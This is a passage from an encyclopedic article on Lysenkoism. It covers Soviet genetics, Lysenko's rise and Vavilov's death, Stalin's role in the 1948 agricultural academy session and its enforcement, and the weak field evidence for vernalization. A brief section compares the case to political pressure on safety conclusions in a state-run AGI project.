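# Lysenkoism and political control of scientific conclusions in state-run research

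## Soviet agriculture, genetics and Lysenko's rise

Lysenkoism was both the theory of heredity and farming that the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976) promoted and the political campaign that imposed it on the country's biologists. Lysenko rejected genetics and held that farmers could reshape the heredity of crops by changing their growing conditions. Communist Party leaders backed him from the early 1930s. In August 1948, with Joseph Stalin's approval, the theory became official doctrine, a state-approved scientific claim that the state's researchers may not dispute. Genetics returned to Soviet teaching and research only after Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, fell from power in October 1964.

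Before Lysenko's rise, the Soviet Union had kept up with other countries in genetics. Its geneticists worked in American and German laboratories in the 1920s, and foreigners came to work in Soviet ones. According to Harper (2017), in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, Soviet scientists were about 20 years ahead of the West in preparing human chromosomes for study.

### Wheat, genes and cold

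Farmers grow two kinds of wheat. They sow winter wheat in autumn, and it needs weeks of cold before it will flower. If sown in spring, it produces leaves but little or no grain. Spring wheat does not need the cold. Winter wheat usually yields more, but a hard winter with little snow can kill it.

Classical genetics, which grew out of Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, explains the difference between winter and spring wheat by genes. These are separate units of heredity, carried on chromosomes inside the cell, and a plant receives one copy of each from each parent. If a breeder crosses a winter wheat with a spring wheat that differs from it in a single gene for the cold requirement, the first generation all behave as spring wheat, because the spring version of the gene masks the winter version. When those plants pollinate themselves, about a quarter of their offspring receive two winter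 copies and need cold again, because the winter version passed through the first generation unaltered. Breeding this way takes years, since breeders must cross the parents, sort the offspring over several seasons until a line breeds true, and then test it in the field.

Vernalization means moistening and chilling seed so that a winter crop sown in spring will flower. The effect is real, and plant physiologists still use the word. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, list American, Russian and German researchers who had studied it before Lysenko without observing any gain in yield.

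Lysenko added the belief that the change was heritable, an instance of the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea that changes an organism undergoes in life pass to its offspring. If it were true, wheat grown from chilled seed would pass on a weaker need for cold, and a few generations of chilling would turn a winter variety into a spring one. Geneticists correctly answered that chilling alters the plant's development but not its genes, so next year's seed needs the same cold. For several years, many Soviet specialists accepted the physiology but rejected the theory of heredity.

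### Research as a branch of the state

Soviet scientists worked almost entirely for the government. The Bolsheviks regarded science as the means of industrializing the country. Kojevnikov (2020) explains in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* that they spent a larger share of the national budget on it than was usual in other countries with established research traditions. In return, they expected useful results. They saw little value in a self-governing academic profession, and state bodies planned which lines of research to fund. The physicist Piotr Kapitza, whom the government had barred from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge, wrote to Niels Bohr in 1936 that the state treated science like a favourite pet without quite knowing how to look after it.

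Control over appointments tightened between 1928 and 1932, when the party set out to replace "bourgeois specialists" with people loyal to its aims. The government forced several rounds of elections on the Soviet Academy of Sciences to dilute the old membership. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 2019) describes how the director of the State Optical Institute in Leningrad resigned in 1932 after a quarrel with ministry officials and young communists over how much applied work the institute should do. The ministry put a party functionary in charge and made a physicist the deputy for scientific matters. This control had limits. In physics, the Academy elections followed the balance of power among the leading institutes more than any political instruction, and several government agencies competed to run research, so a scientist who lost one patron might find another. By the end of the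 1930s, the party's Central Committee had become, in effect, the only political sponsor of Soviet science, with the power to fund research, appoint its heads and punish its staff.

The Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, or Lenin Academy, directed Soviet farm research. Its first president, from 1929, was the botanist and geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had travelled to about 50 countries to collect seed for breeding. The research network grew very fast. William Bateson, a British geneticist with whom Vavilov had once studied, visited in 1925 and reported 350 employees and twelve outlying stations at Vavilov's institute. By 1933, according to *Vavilov and his Institute* (Loskutov, 1999), the Lenin Academy had 407 institutions, including 111 research institutes and 206 specialized regional stations. Vavilov reported in 1935 that its leadership could not properly manage such a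 scattered network. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen, in an essay that von Storch (2010) published as *Nils Roll-Hansen*, adds that the usual standards of scientific qualification could not be maintained at such a pace.

The Lenin Academy's task soon became desperate. From the end of the 1920s the government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain through compulsory deliveries to the state, known as procurement. Farming went into crisis, drought and crop failure worsened it, and the famine of 1932–33 killed about 6 million people. Scientists could not safely propose undoing collectivization, so the remaining remedies were better seed and new techniques, which the leadership wanted at once.

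### Lysenko's rise

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family, studied agronomy in Kiev and in 1925 took a post at a breeding station run by Vavilov's institute in Gandzha, Azerbaijan. His job was to find peas and other legumes that would grow there through the winter and feed livestock in early spring. Some pea varieties that ripened early in Kiev ripened late in Gandzha. According to Loskutov, Lysenko concluded that ripening time depended less on the variety than on growing conditions, especially temperature. He went on to experiment with chilled cereal seed.

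In 1929 Lysenko presented this work at a national congress of geneticists and breeders and moved to an institute in Odessa. Ukraine's commissar (minister) for agriculture, Aleksandr Shlikhter, was already promoting vernalization as a near-miraculous technique. That November, four leading specialists wrote in the farm press that the method was promising but needed comprehensive testing before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use, and the trials that followed were inadequate.

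Lysenko's larger promise was to breed a new crop variety in two to three years, when geneticists said they would need four to five. Officials had to choose between these offers years before they could check either, and the shorter one suited a government that had been through a famine. In January 1936 Lysenko told a meeting of farm workers in Moscow that he had bred a spring wheat in two and a half years. He also promised a new cotton for southern Ukraine by October, but it did not appear. Borinskaya and colleagues describe a pattern in which Lysenko covered each failure with a new promise of higher yields.

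Lysenko's background also helped him, since the party wanted specialists from worker and peasant families. He had further help from Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher with no formal training in biology who headed a society of Marxist biologists. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Prezent joined Lysenko in February 1932. Other accounts date their close cooperation to 1934, when Prezent moved to Odessa. The later date fits better with Lysenko's public statements, which became political in tone at about that time. Prezent became the chief ideologist of the doctrine that Lysenko's side called Michurinist biology from 1935. Its supporters denied that genes exist and claimed that breeders could "retrain" a plant's heredity. They named it after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, who had just died and whose method of crossing distantly related plants owed nothing to Lysenko's ideas.

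Lysenko also had help from Vavilov, whom he would later displace. Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, instructed Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues place this order after the famine, but Iakovlev was already backing Lysenko before the worst of it. Loskutov prints a letter in which Vavilov passes on Iakovlev's offer to send Lysenko to a genetics congress in the United States in August 1932.

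Vavilov supported Lysenko far more than he was ordered to. He proposed Lysenko for an award in 1933 and for corresponding membership of the Academy of Sciences in 1934, and he praised the work in the same terms in letters to colleagues, so fear of the commissar does not seem to explain his support. His reason was technical: many southern varieties in his seed collection would not mature in Russian conditions, or flowered at the wrong time to cross with local ones, and vernalization might solve both problems. Vavilov was still defending Lysenko vigorously in scientific debates in the summer of 1935, according to Roll-Hansen's essay, which von Storch published.

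### The purges and Vavilov's death

By then vernalization was giving disappointing results on farms, and Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies. The government removed Vavilov from the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1935 but kept him as vice-president. At a session of the academy in December 1936, Vavilov, still courteous, set out the disagreement. The American geneticist Hermann Muller had shown that X-rays cause mutations, so genes can change. No precise experiment supported Lysenko's further claim that an experimenter could change a gene in any chosen direction. Harper judges that the geneticists clearly won the scientific argument but had lost the political one in advance, since the debate served to identify them.

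The Great Purge, Stalin's nationwide campaign of arrests and executions, was already under way in April 1937, when Lysenko complained at a meeting that the Lenin Academy's leaders gave his work poor support. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, A. I. Muralov, and two deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and G. K. Meister. It shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. It also closed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics and shot the institute's director, Solomon Levit. These deaths do not show how dangerous it was to oppose Lysenko, because the purge struck every part of Soviet public life and nobody has an exact count of the victims who were geneticists. But they did clear the way for Lysenko, who became president of the Lenin Academy in 1938.

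Vavilov now answered to Lysenko. In March 1939 he told his staff, "We shall go to the pyre, we shall burn," and said he would not give up his convictions just because people in high posts wanted him to. In June, Prezent and Lysenko wrote to the head of government, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. In November, despite what he had told his staff, Vavilov signed an order at Lysenko's request that removed genetic research from his institute's plan for 1940.

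Police arrested Vavilov on 6 August 1940, during a seed-collecting trip in western Ukraine. The arrest order accused him of assigning parts of his institute to discredit the theories of Lysenko and Michurin. Interrogators questioned him about 400 times over 11 months. On 9 July 1941 a military court took a few minutes to sentence him to death for sabotage and belonging to anti-Soviet organizations. The authorities did not execute him. They moved him to a prison in Saratov as German troops approached Moscow, and he starved to death there in January 1943.

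Lysenko's role in Vavilov's arrest is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that the letter to Molotov prompted the arrest, but the secret police had opened a file on Vavilov in 1931, when he still supported Lysenko. Kolchinsky, in *«Cultural Revolution» in the USSR in 1929–1932*, likewise dates the main charges against Vavilov's school to those years: a wrong research strategy, neglect of farm practice, theories hostile to Marxism, and sympathy for bourgeois science. Others had made these charges before Lysenko and Prezent took them up.

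They still benefited from it. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. A former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides took over the plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least 10 of the institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and another 12 spent years in prison or exile. Even so, universities kept teaching genetics and biologists kept criticizing Lysenko until 1948.

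### Timeline, 1928–1965

Lysenko's position after the war was less secure than his honours suggest. Pollock (2017), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, describes harsh criticism of him inside the Central Committee while Stalin was still alive.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | The party begins its "cultural revolution" in science and education; Lysenko publishes a paper on chilling and plant development |
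| 1929 | Vavilov becomes first president of the Lenin Academy; Lysenko moves to Odessa; mass collectivization begins |
| 1931 | The government orders farms to use vernalization |
| 1932–33 | Famine kills about 6 million people |
| 1935 | Vavilov loses the presidency; Lysenko adopts Michurin's name for his doctrine |
| December 1936 | The Lenin Academy debates genetics |
| 1936–38 | The state shoots 12 of the Lenin Academy's 52 full members |
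| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of the Lenin Academy |
| August 1940 | Police arrest Vavilov |
| January 1943 | Vavilov dies in prison in Saratov |
| 1946–47 | A post-war famine kills about 2 million people |
| 31 July–7 August 1948 | A session of the Lenin Academy makes Michurinist biology official doctrine |
| Early 1950s | Critics attack Lysenko inside the Central Committee |
| March 1953 | Stalin dies; Khrushchev, the next leader, also comes to support Lysenko |
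| October 1964 | Khrushchev falls, and genetics begins to return to teaching and research |
| 1965 | Lysenko loses the directorship of the Institute of Genetics |

### The comparison with artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A nationalized AGI project would be a government-owned or government-directed effort to build it. A commission that advises the US Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the proposal as part of a suicide race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines how to reduce the risks if the US government did take direct control. Staff on such a project would have to reach safety conclusions, meaning findings on whether an AI system is safe enough to train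 further, use or release. People cite Lysenko here because the government would pay the researchers, choose their directors and perhaps badly want one answer, as Soviet leaders did when they preferred two years to five. The Soviet case is extreme, since the state also shot scientists. Roll-Hansen argues that it is still worth studying because its extremity makes visible mechanisms that also work under more normal conditions.

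## What the archives show about the August 1948 session

Before the archival discoveries of the 1990s, historians knew fairly well what the geneticists and Lysenko's followers had argued about. But, as Kojevnikov (1997) writes, they could only guess at the motives of Stalin's government. They now have Lysenko's letters to Stalin, Stalin's answer, the protocols of the Politburo (the small group of party leaders around Stalin), the log of visitors to Stalin's office, and the typescript of Lysenko's speech with Stalin's corrections. These papers show that Stalin told Lysenko which side he favoured nine months before the session.

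### Critics and letters, 1945–47

Lysenko's position had weakened after the war. In July 1945 the Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, elected the physicist Sergei Vavilov as its president. His brother Nikolai had died in prison two years earlier. Stalin made the final choice, but according to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), scientists took it as a sign that the persecution of geneticists had ended. That December the academy's leaders opposed Lysenko's election to its governing Presidium. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist who worked in the Central Committee's propaganda department in 1945–46, wrote to the Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Western Allies. He asked for a second institute of genetics with himself as director. The Academy of Sciences did plan one, but for another geneticist, Nikolai Dubinin.

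The quarrel reached the newspapers in November 1947, when Lysenko published an article in *Literaturnaia gazeta* denying that members of the same species compete. Darwin's theory of natural selection depends on that competition, so the article also provoked biologists outside genetics. Four scientists replied together on 29 November: the dean of biology at Moscow State University, the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen, a biogeographer, and a plant physiologist. More criticism followed at three conferences that winter, two at the university and one at the Academy of Sciences.

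By then Lysenko had asked Stalin for help. He sent his letter on 27 October, before the newspaper dispute began, so he was not responding to that dispute, although Borinskaya and colleagues present the letter as a search for protection. In part of it he reported on trials of branching wheat, a variety that interested Stalin personally. In the rest, he wrote that Western genetics served eugenics and racism, not farming, and asked for administrative measures to favour Michurinist biology in research and teaching.

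Stalin answered on 31 October. Most of his letter, which Medvedev prints, is advice about where to plant the wheat. Stalin thought Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, so he would have tried Kiev or western Ukraine. In one short paragraph on theory near the end, he called Michurin's position the only scientific one, wrote that "the future belongs to Michurin", and dismissed the "Weismannists". These were followers of August Weismann, the German biologist who had argued that changes to an animal's body do not reach its reproductive cells and so cannot be inherited.

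Borinskaya and colleagues say that Stalin also promised Lysenko the party's support. In the text that Medvedev prints, Stalin offers only the government's support for the wheat trials. He did not mention the administrative measures Lysenko had asked for, and he took no known action against the geneticists for the next seven months.

### Yuri Zhdanov's lecture

In December 1947 Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist in his late twenties, took charge of science in the Central Committee's propaganda department. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the Politburo member responsible for ideology. Several of Lysenko's opponents complained to Yuri, and on 10 April 1948 he lectured party propagandists on disputed questions in Darwinism.

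According to *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998), Zhdanov said that the dispute was between two schools of Soviet biology, not between Soviet and bourgeois science. He said that both schools had achievements and both had gone to extremes. In his view, Lysenko had begun as a pioneer but had stopped criticizing himself, and had done direct harm by suppressing other approaches. He argued that no school should hold a monopoly in any field of research. Zhdanov told the audience that these were his personal views, but Lysenko feared that party workers around the country would take them as an instruction.

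Lysenko was not invited, but according to Kojevnikov he listened in secret. Medvedev says he read the text, which he got from a friendly philosopher, Mark Mitin. On 17 April Lysenko wrote to Stalin and the elder Zhdanov, presenting himself as a loyal scientist outside the party who could not tell whether the party had lost confidence in him or a young official had blundered. Kojevnikov thinks this was clever. The conventions of Soviet public life did not allow a man in Lysenko's position to object to criticism from below, so he described his school as a minority under attack from the authorities. When no answer came, he wrote to the minister of agriculture on 11 May, offering to resign as president of the Lenin Academy. The party leadership controlled that post, so the minister could not accept the resignation, and the matter went to the Politburo.

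Kojevnikov dates Stalin's reaction to June. Medvedev dates it to late May and has better evidence. He uses the diary of Viacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of government, which describes a meeting on 31 May. According to Malyshev, Stalin said that party members had no right to personal opinions on such matters. Stalin also said that Lysenko had faults, had made mistakes "as a scientist and a person", and needed supervision, but that anyone who tried to destroy him as a scientist was helping people like Zhebrak. The memoirs of Dmitrii Shepilov, Yuri Zhdanov's superior, contain a fiercer version in which Stalin demands that the party crush "our own Morganists", meaning followers of the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan. The diary deserves more weight because Shepilov had approved the lecture and was writing long afterwards, when having opposed Lysenko reflected well on him.

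On Shepilov's advice, the younger Zhdanov wrote a letter of self-criticism. Stalin liked him and let him keep his job. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, did not print the letter until August.

### From a party resolution to a meeting of scientists

Andrei Zhdanov at first prepared to settle the matter by party decree. Shepilov and Mitin finished a report on Soviet biology by 7 July, and Zhdanov and his rival Georgii Malenkov signed a draft resolution for the Central Committee. Stalin rejected this plan because he wanted Lysenko to give the report himself, at a meeting of scientists. On 15 July the Politburo agreed to appoint a group of Michurinists to the Lenin Academy and to let Lysenko address it, partly to repair the damage that Yuri Zhdanov's "incorrect report" had done him.

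The leaders had therefore decided the result and left scientists to announce it. Kojevnikov regards this as normal practice. Party leaders considered themselves competent to judge novels and films, and condemned works in the party's own name. In the sciences, they preferred to stay out of public view and leave the verdict to a representative meeting of scholars. Medvedev gives a more personal explanation, and both could be true. He says Stalin had come to believe that every branch of science needed one leading authority, and hoped Lysenko would do for biology what Igor Kurchatov, who led the atomic bomb project, was doing for physics.

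### Stalin's corrections

Malenkov sent Lysenko's draft unchanged to Stalin's country house on 23 July. The visitors' log records that Malenkov and Lysenko entered Stalin's Kremlin office at 10:10 p.m. on 27 July. Three days after Stalin's death, Lysenko recalled in *Pravda* that Stalin had spent about an hour explaining his corrections. Lysenko kept the 49-page typescript in his office for years to show to guests. After Stalin died, he gave the original to the party archive, where the historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found it in the early 1990s. Medvedev draws on their work to describe the following changes.

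| Lysenko's draft | Stalin's change |
|---|---|
| The title referred to "Soviet" biological science | He struck out "Soviet" |
| A section attacked the false foundations of "bourgeois biology" | He deleted the section |
| Lysenko asserted that all science has a class basis | He wrote in the margin: "Ha, ha, ha ... And mathematics? And Darwin?" |
| "Bourgeois world view" | "Idealist world view" |
| "Bourgeois genetics" | "Reactionary genetics" |
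| Lysenko criticized Morgan and the Danish geneticist Wilhelm Johannsen | He asked in the margin about Weismann, and Lysenko's side added twelve paragraphs attacking Weismann |
| Lysenko defended the inheritance of acquired characteristics | He added a sentence saying that its supporters had been closer to the truth than Weismann's in the disputes of 1900–1925 |

The Lenin Academy (VASKhNIL)'s stenographic report of the session, *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), fits this account. In the printed speech, twelve consecutive paragraphs on Weismann come just before the attack on Morgan. However, Stalin left politics in the speech, and one section is still called "Two worlds, two ideologies in biology". He did not change how other people talked either, since the session still condemned servility towards "bourgeois science" in its letter of greeting to him.

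The corrections are evidence against the common view that Stalin condemned genetics because Marxist theory required a separate science for each class, an idea he found funny. "Idealist" was still a serious charge in Soviet philosophy, where it described theories that put mind or spirit before matter, and "reactionary" was a political insult. But without the word "bourgeois", Lysenko was claiming that classical genetics was false everywhere, not just that it was the science of the wrong class. The sentence Stalin added, unprompted, also suggests that he believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Medvedev finds the same belief in an essay Stalin published in 1906.

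The typescript is less helpful in explaining why Stalin intervened at all. He made the corrections two months after deciding to protect Lysenko, so they are better evidence of how he wanted the decision defended than of how he reached it. Medvedev thinks Western success with the atomic bomb had persuaded Stalin that science has no class basis. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the date and Stalin's other speeches. Borinskaya and colleagues give more weight to the famine of 1946–47, for which the government needed both a remedy and people to blame. Stalin may also simply have wanted the wheat. He could have had all these motives at once, and the corrections do not distinguish between them.

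### The session, 31 July–7 August 1948

The Academy of Sciences had a better claim than the Lenin Academy to judge a theory of heredity, but many more of its members opposed Lysenko. The organizers worked fast, and most critics outside the Lenin Academy did not know about the meeting. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport heard of it by chance at the last moment and had some trouble getting into the building.

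About 700 people attended the session, including agronomists, economists, and specialists in livestock and farm machinery, as well as biologists. The stenographic report records 47 full members of the academy as present. The authorities had just appointed 35 new members, who made up about three-quarters of the full members present if they all came. Lysenko opened the first sitting on the evening of 31 July, welcomed the new members and gave his report. The next day the participants visited his experimental station to see the branching wheat. The debate ran from 2 to 6 August.

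Borinskaya and colleagues count 56 speakers in the debate, of whom 8 defended genetics. The stenographic report's table of contents also lists 56, although the list of names in its introduction leaves one out. Borinskaya and colleagues write that until *Pravda* printed Lysenko's report on 4 August, some participants still believed the party would not decide scientific questions. Of the eight defenders, only Rapoport spoke before that date. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii spoke on the morning of the 4th, and the other six on the 5th and 6th. Most of the defenders therefore spoke after the party's newspaper had published Lysenko's report, which makes them look less naive and braver.

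Those who defended genetics were careful not to attack the achievements that Michurinist biology claimed. They asked for genetics to continue alongside it and for free discussion between the schools. Zhebrak and the geneticist Sos Alikhanian warned that a ban would hurt farming. Zavadovskii pointed to the millions of hectares sown with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Petr Zhukovskii, a plant breeder, invited Lysenko to write a textbook and offered to accept his method if it worked in practice. Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who headed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, denied that his institution had driven out Michurinists and defended the geneticists on his staff.

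Two of the eight discussed the science in more detail. Rapoport described his work on chemicals that cause mutations, which could give breeders new material faster. He said biology was close to understanding what genes are. He also argued that it was Lysenko who had abandoned Darwin, since selection explains much less if organisms adapt directly to their surroundings and pass on those adaptations. Schmalhausen explained how mutation, environment and selection work together in evolution, and showed how little biology Prezent and his associates knew.

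Zhukovskii also asked for another, properly free discussion elsewhere. Nikolai Nuzhdin, on Lysenko's side, had already argued that the two schools had held their discussion in 1939, at a Marxist journal, and that the geneticists had kept fighting after losing it. Kojevnikov recognizes a party rule in this argument. Communists could debate an issue before a party congress voted, but the party treated anyone who continued afterwards as part of a disloyal faction and dealt with factions by administrative means.

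Almost all the other 48 speakers praised Lysenko, including 15 of the newly appointed academicians. Many complained that geneticists had oppressed them. Zinovy Beletsky of Moscow State University was one of the philosophers who took Lysenko's side, and his speech of 3 August is available in English as *The struggle for a dialectical-materialist direction in biology* (Beletsky, 1948). Some of the praise was certainly insincere. Pavel Lukianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the session that he had relied on Michurinist biology. Officials still wanted to be sure of the numbers, and on 6 August the Central Committee's agricultural department sent Malenkov a long report showing that most speakers supported Lysenko.

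### The announcement and the recantations

Lysenko waited until the start of his closing speech to disclose the Central Committee's position on his report. He said that someone had sent up a note asking about this, and replied that the Committee "has examined my report and approved it". The audience stood and applauded. One English translation, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (Lysenko, 1948), dates the speech to 5 August. The stenographic report places it at the tenth and last sitting, on the morning of 7 August, the day *Pravda* printed Yuri Zhdanov's letter.

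Medvedev says that the Central Committee had not approved the report, and that Stalin told Lysenko on 27 July to say it had. The visitors' log is evidence that the two men met, but Medvedev cites no document for the instruction. Other members of the Politburo joined them that night, so the leadership knew of the report even if the Committee never voted on it.

In the rest of the speech Lysenko did answer some of the geneticists' arguments. He said that their best-known wheats, such as Lutescens 062, came from old-fashioned selection within mixed local varieties, not from Mendelian genetics. When he asked a breeder in the hall whether that wheat had been present in the local variety all along, someone called out that it certainly had. This was a reasonable objection to the geneticists' claims for those wheats, but it was not evidence for his own theory. His main complaint against genetics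 was that it relied on chance, because mutations happen at random and parents' chromosomes sort at random into their offspring. He said that science was "the enemy of chance" and that physics and chemistry had become exact by getting rid of it, although by 1948 physicists had been using probability for decades.

Three of the eight defenders then asked to speak: Zhukovskii, Alikhanian and Ilya Poliakov, a professor of biology. Zhukovskii said he had not slept, called his earlier speech unworthy of a party member and promised to fight for Michurinist biology. Alikhanian promised to rid his work of reactionary views and to remake his students and colleagues. When he addressed those who shared his views, someone in the hall asked whether he meant his former allies or his present ones.

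Both men insisted that they had made up their minds the night before, without knowing that Zhdanov's letter would appear, and both named the session's chairman, a deputy minister, as their witness. This may have been true, but they clearly expected the audience to doubt it. None of the three gave way completely. Zhukovskii said he still believed in competition within a species. Alikhanian said it would be naive to think that anyone wanted them to discard everything useful in the old science, and Poliakov said that a serious scientist does not rebuild his views in an emergency. The session then approved Lysenko's report unanimously.

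The other defenders, except Rapoport, later recanted. Zhebrak wrote in a letter to *Pravda*, quoted in TIME's *Dear Teacher*, that as a party member he could not keep views that the Central Committee had "recognized as erroneous". He gave no scientific reason for changing his mind. Rapoport refused to admit any mistakes. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

### Enforcement

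The Central Committee's Secretariat, which ran the party's daily business, began replacing people on 9 August. Vsevolod Stoletov, a deputy director of Lysenko's Institute of Genetics, replaced Nemchinov as head of the Timiryazev Academy. Prezent became head of biology at Moscow State University and also took over the department of Darwinism in Leningrad. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Michurinists or had failed to teach students in the Michurinist spirit. He also told the heads of universities and colleges to reorganize their teaching and research around the new doctrine.

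Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, including 66 professors. Kojevnikov writes that the ministry removed more than 100 professors, but he may be counting the same people and using "professor" more loosely. Strunnikov put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts at several thousand. Moscow State University dismissed everyone in its departments of genetics and Darwinism. More than 50 people lost their posts in the Siberian town of Tomsk.

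Some scientists killed themselves. One was Konstantin Murashinskii, a specialist in fungi in Omsk, who had refused to accept the session's results and was accused of fascism. Another was Dmitrii Sabinin, the plant physiologist who had signed the reply to Lysenko in *Literaturnaia gazeta*. Iurii Polianskii, whom Leningrad State University dismissed, said in 1987 that people had been less afraid for themselves than of giving up their friends' names under torture.

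The Academy of Sciences purged itself, which limited its losses. At a meeting on 24–26 August Sergei Vavilov accused its Presidium, which he chaired, of having been too neutral, and he promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". The Presidium replaced Leon Orbeli, the physiologist in charge of the biology division, because he would not repent convincingly. Its resolution of 26 August also removed other senior biologists and closed laboratories, according to the summary in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948). The Presidium gave the biology division a month to plan the reorganization of two institutes and its publishing council a month to make room for Michurinist works, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Michurinist Biology*. In his diary Vavilov called it all "so sad and shameful". Borinskaya and colleagues judge that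 his compromise kept staff losses at the academy below those in the universities.

The authorities withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. They also destroyed mutant strains, which harmed research more because such stocks may take years to build up and, unlike books, cannot be recovered from a library. Kaftanov's ministry wanted to remove a number of biology books from public libraries, and the propaganda department agreed, but the Secretariat refused. Meanwhile, the state printed 200,000 copies of the stenographic report.

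### Copies of the session, 1948–50

Other disciplines began to imitate the session within weeks. In October 1948, linguists in Leningrad held a meeting and took the titles of its two main talks from Lysenko's report. The speakers described two trends in linguistics, as Lysenko had in biology, although linguistics had three. The Central Committee shelved a similar meeting planned for physics.

The large meetings in the life sciences came in 1950. Yuri Zhdanov was the main organizer of the first, a joint session on physiology held by the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences from 28 June to 4 July. Having learned from 1948, he spent about a year preparing it and obtained Stalin's approval in advance. He later said that he had wanted something more reasonable than the August session, but Kojevnikov found in the archives that Zhdanov's aim was to break up Orbeli's control of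 the institutes founded by the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Pavlov's other pupils were glad to help and hoped for a share of that control. The session replaced Orbeli's monopoly with another, and its official test was loyalty to Pavlov's teaching, which had never been part of Marxism.

The sessions on cytology (the study of cells) and microbiology did more direct damage to knowledge. Speakers celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who said she had watched cells form from unstructured living matter, and Gevork Boshian, who said that viruses and bacteria could turn into each other. Both claims were false. Biologists had held since the nineteenth century that cells come only from other cells.

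### What such archives can prove

The documents are clearest on dates and procedure. They leave no real doubt that Stalin chose the winning side before the debate of 2–6 August and that the Politburo arranged the new appointments.

The archives contain much weaker evidence about motives. People who wrote to Stalin used arguments they thought would persuade him, so Lysenko's remarks about racism and eugenics are poor evidence of his own beliefs. The only records of the most important conversations are a diary and some self-interested memoirs. Yuri Zhdanov's father lost his position to Malenkov in July and died at the end of August. Even with the Politburo protocols, Kojevnikov could not tell whether Yuri's lecture contributed to his father's fall or whether his father's decline had already cleared the way for Lysenko's supporters.

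A missing document proves little in such a system. Medvedev writes that the police deliberately kept Stalin's and Lysenko's signatures off all the papers for Nikolai Vavilov's arrest in 1940 to hide both men's part in it. Even the stenographic report needs to be read with some care, because one of its three editors, Stoletov, had spoken for Lysenko at the session and had Nemchinov's job by the time the book went to press on 21 August.

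The papers from one session cannot establish a general policy towards science. Stalin also intervened in linguistics in 1950, but there he overthrew the dominant Soviet doctrine and restored the approach linguists used abroad. Historians also disagree about how much of the August session was Stalin's work and how much came from biologists competing for his support.

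## Field trials, farm questionnaires and the explaining away of failure

By August 1948, when Lysenko's theory became official doctrine, Soviet farms had been using his methods for 17 years, long enough to find out whether they raised yields. Vernalization, the oldest and most widespread method, had almost no effect on yields, and critics had said so in print by 1936. Farms kept using it for years anyway, and Lysenko kept recommending new methods on equally weak evidence.

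### Vernalization on the farm

Farm workers soaked the seed until it began to sprout and then kept it cold. According to Zhivotovsky's defence of Lysenko, *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko", 2014), spring wheat needed one to two weeks at 5–10°C and winter wheat four to seven weeks at lower temperatures. If the room was slightly too warm or the grain too wet, the seed overheated or grew long sprouts, which snapped off during mechanical sowing. The right combination of time and temperature depended on both the variety and the region.

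According to *Revelations in Science*, a popular essay by the journalist Burda, farms also had to put in a great deal of labour, sow twice as much seed to make up for damaged grains, and accept a higher risk of covered smut, a fungal disease. The labour cost the state little. In the 1930s, the state's price for compulsory grain deliveries covered only about 20% of the cost of production, according to *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity ...* (Merl, 2016). Members of the collective farms made up the difference with largely unpaid work.

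The campaign also changed what vernalization was supposed to do. A farmer can check the original effect on winter wheat by seeing whether the field forms ears, but spring wheat forms ears anyway. Lysenko argued that treating it would make the plants develop faster, fill their grain in better weather and so yield more. Zhivotovsky himself writes that some spring crops need a little cold as they sprout, and early sowing gives them all they need. If so, the treatment had little left to add. Any gain would be small compared with the ordinary differences in soil, weather and weeding between two fields, and nobody could detect it without weighing many harvests.

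Burda gives the area that farms sowed with vernalized seed:

| Year | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 2.1 |
| 1937 | 8.9 |
| 1940 | 14.0 |

These figures probably reflect what farms reported better than what they did. Zhivotovsky writes that vernalization never caught on as a mass method in the 1930s, which is hard to reconcile with 14 million hectares unless much of that area existed mainly on paper. Loskutov notes that people also came to use "vernalization" for almost anything done to a crop before planting to suit it to local conditions, including letting potatoes sprout.

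Farms had been under government orders to use vernalization since 1931, so even a correct figure for the area sown this way would be no evidence about yields. Supporters still cited the area in the method's favor. When Vavilov proposed Lysenko for the Academy of Sciences in 1934, he admitted that the nature of vernalization needed more research, but wrote that the method was already so well developed that the authorities had allotted millions of hectares to it that year.

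### Evidence from questionnaires

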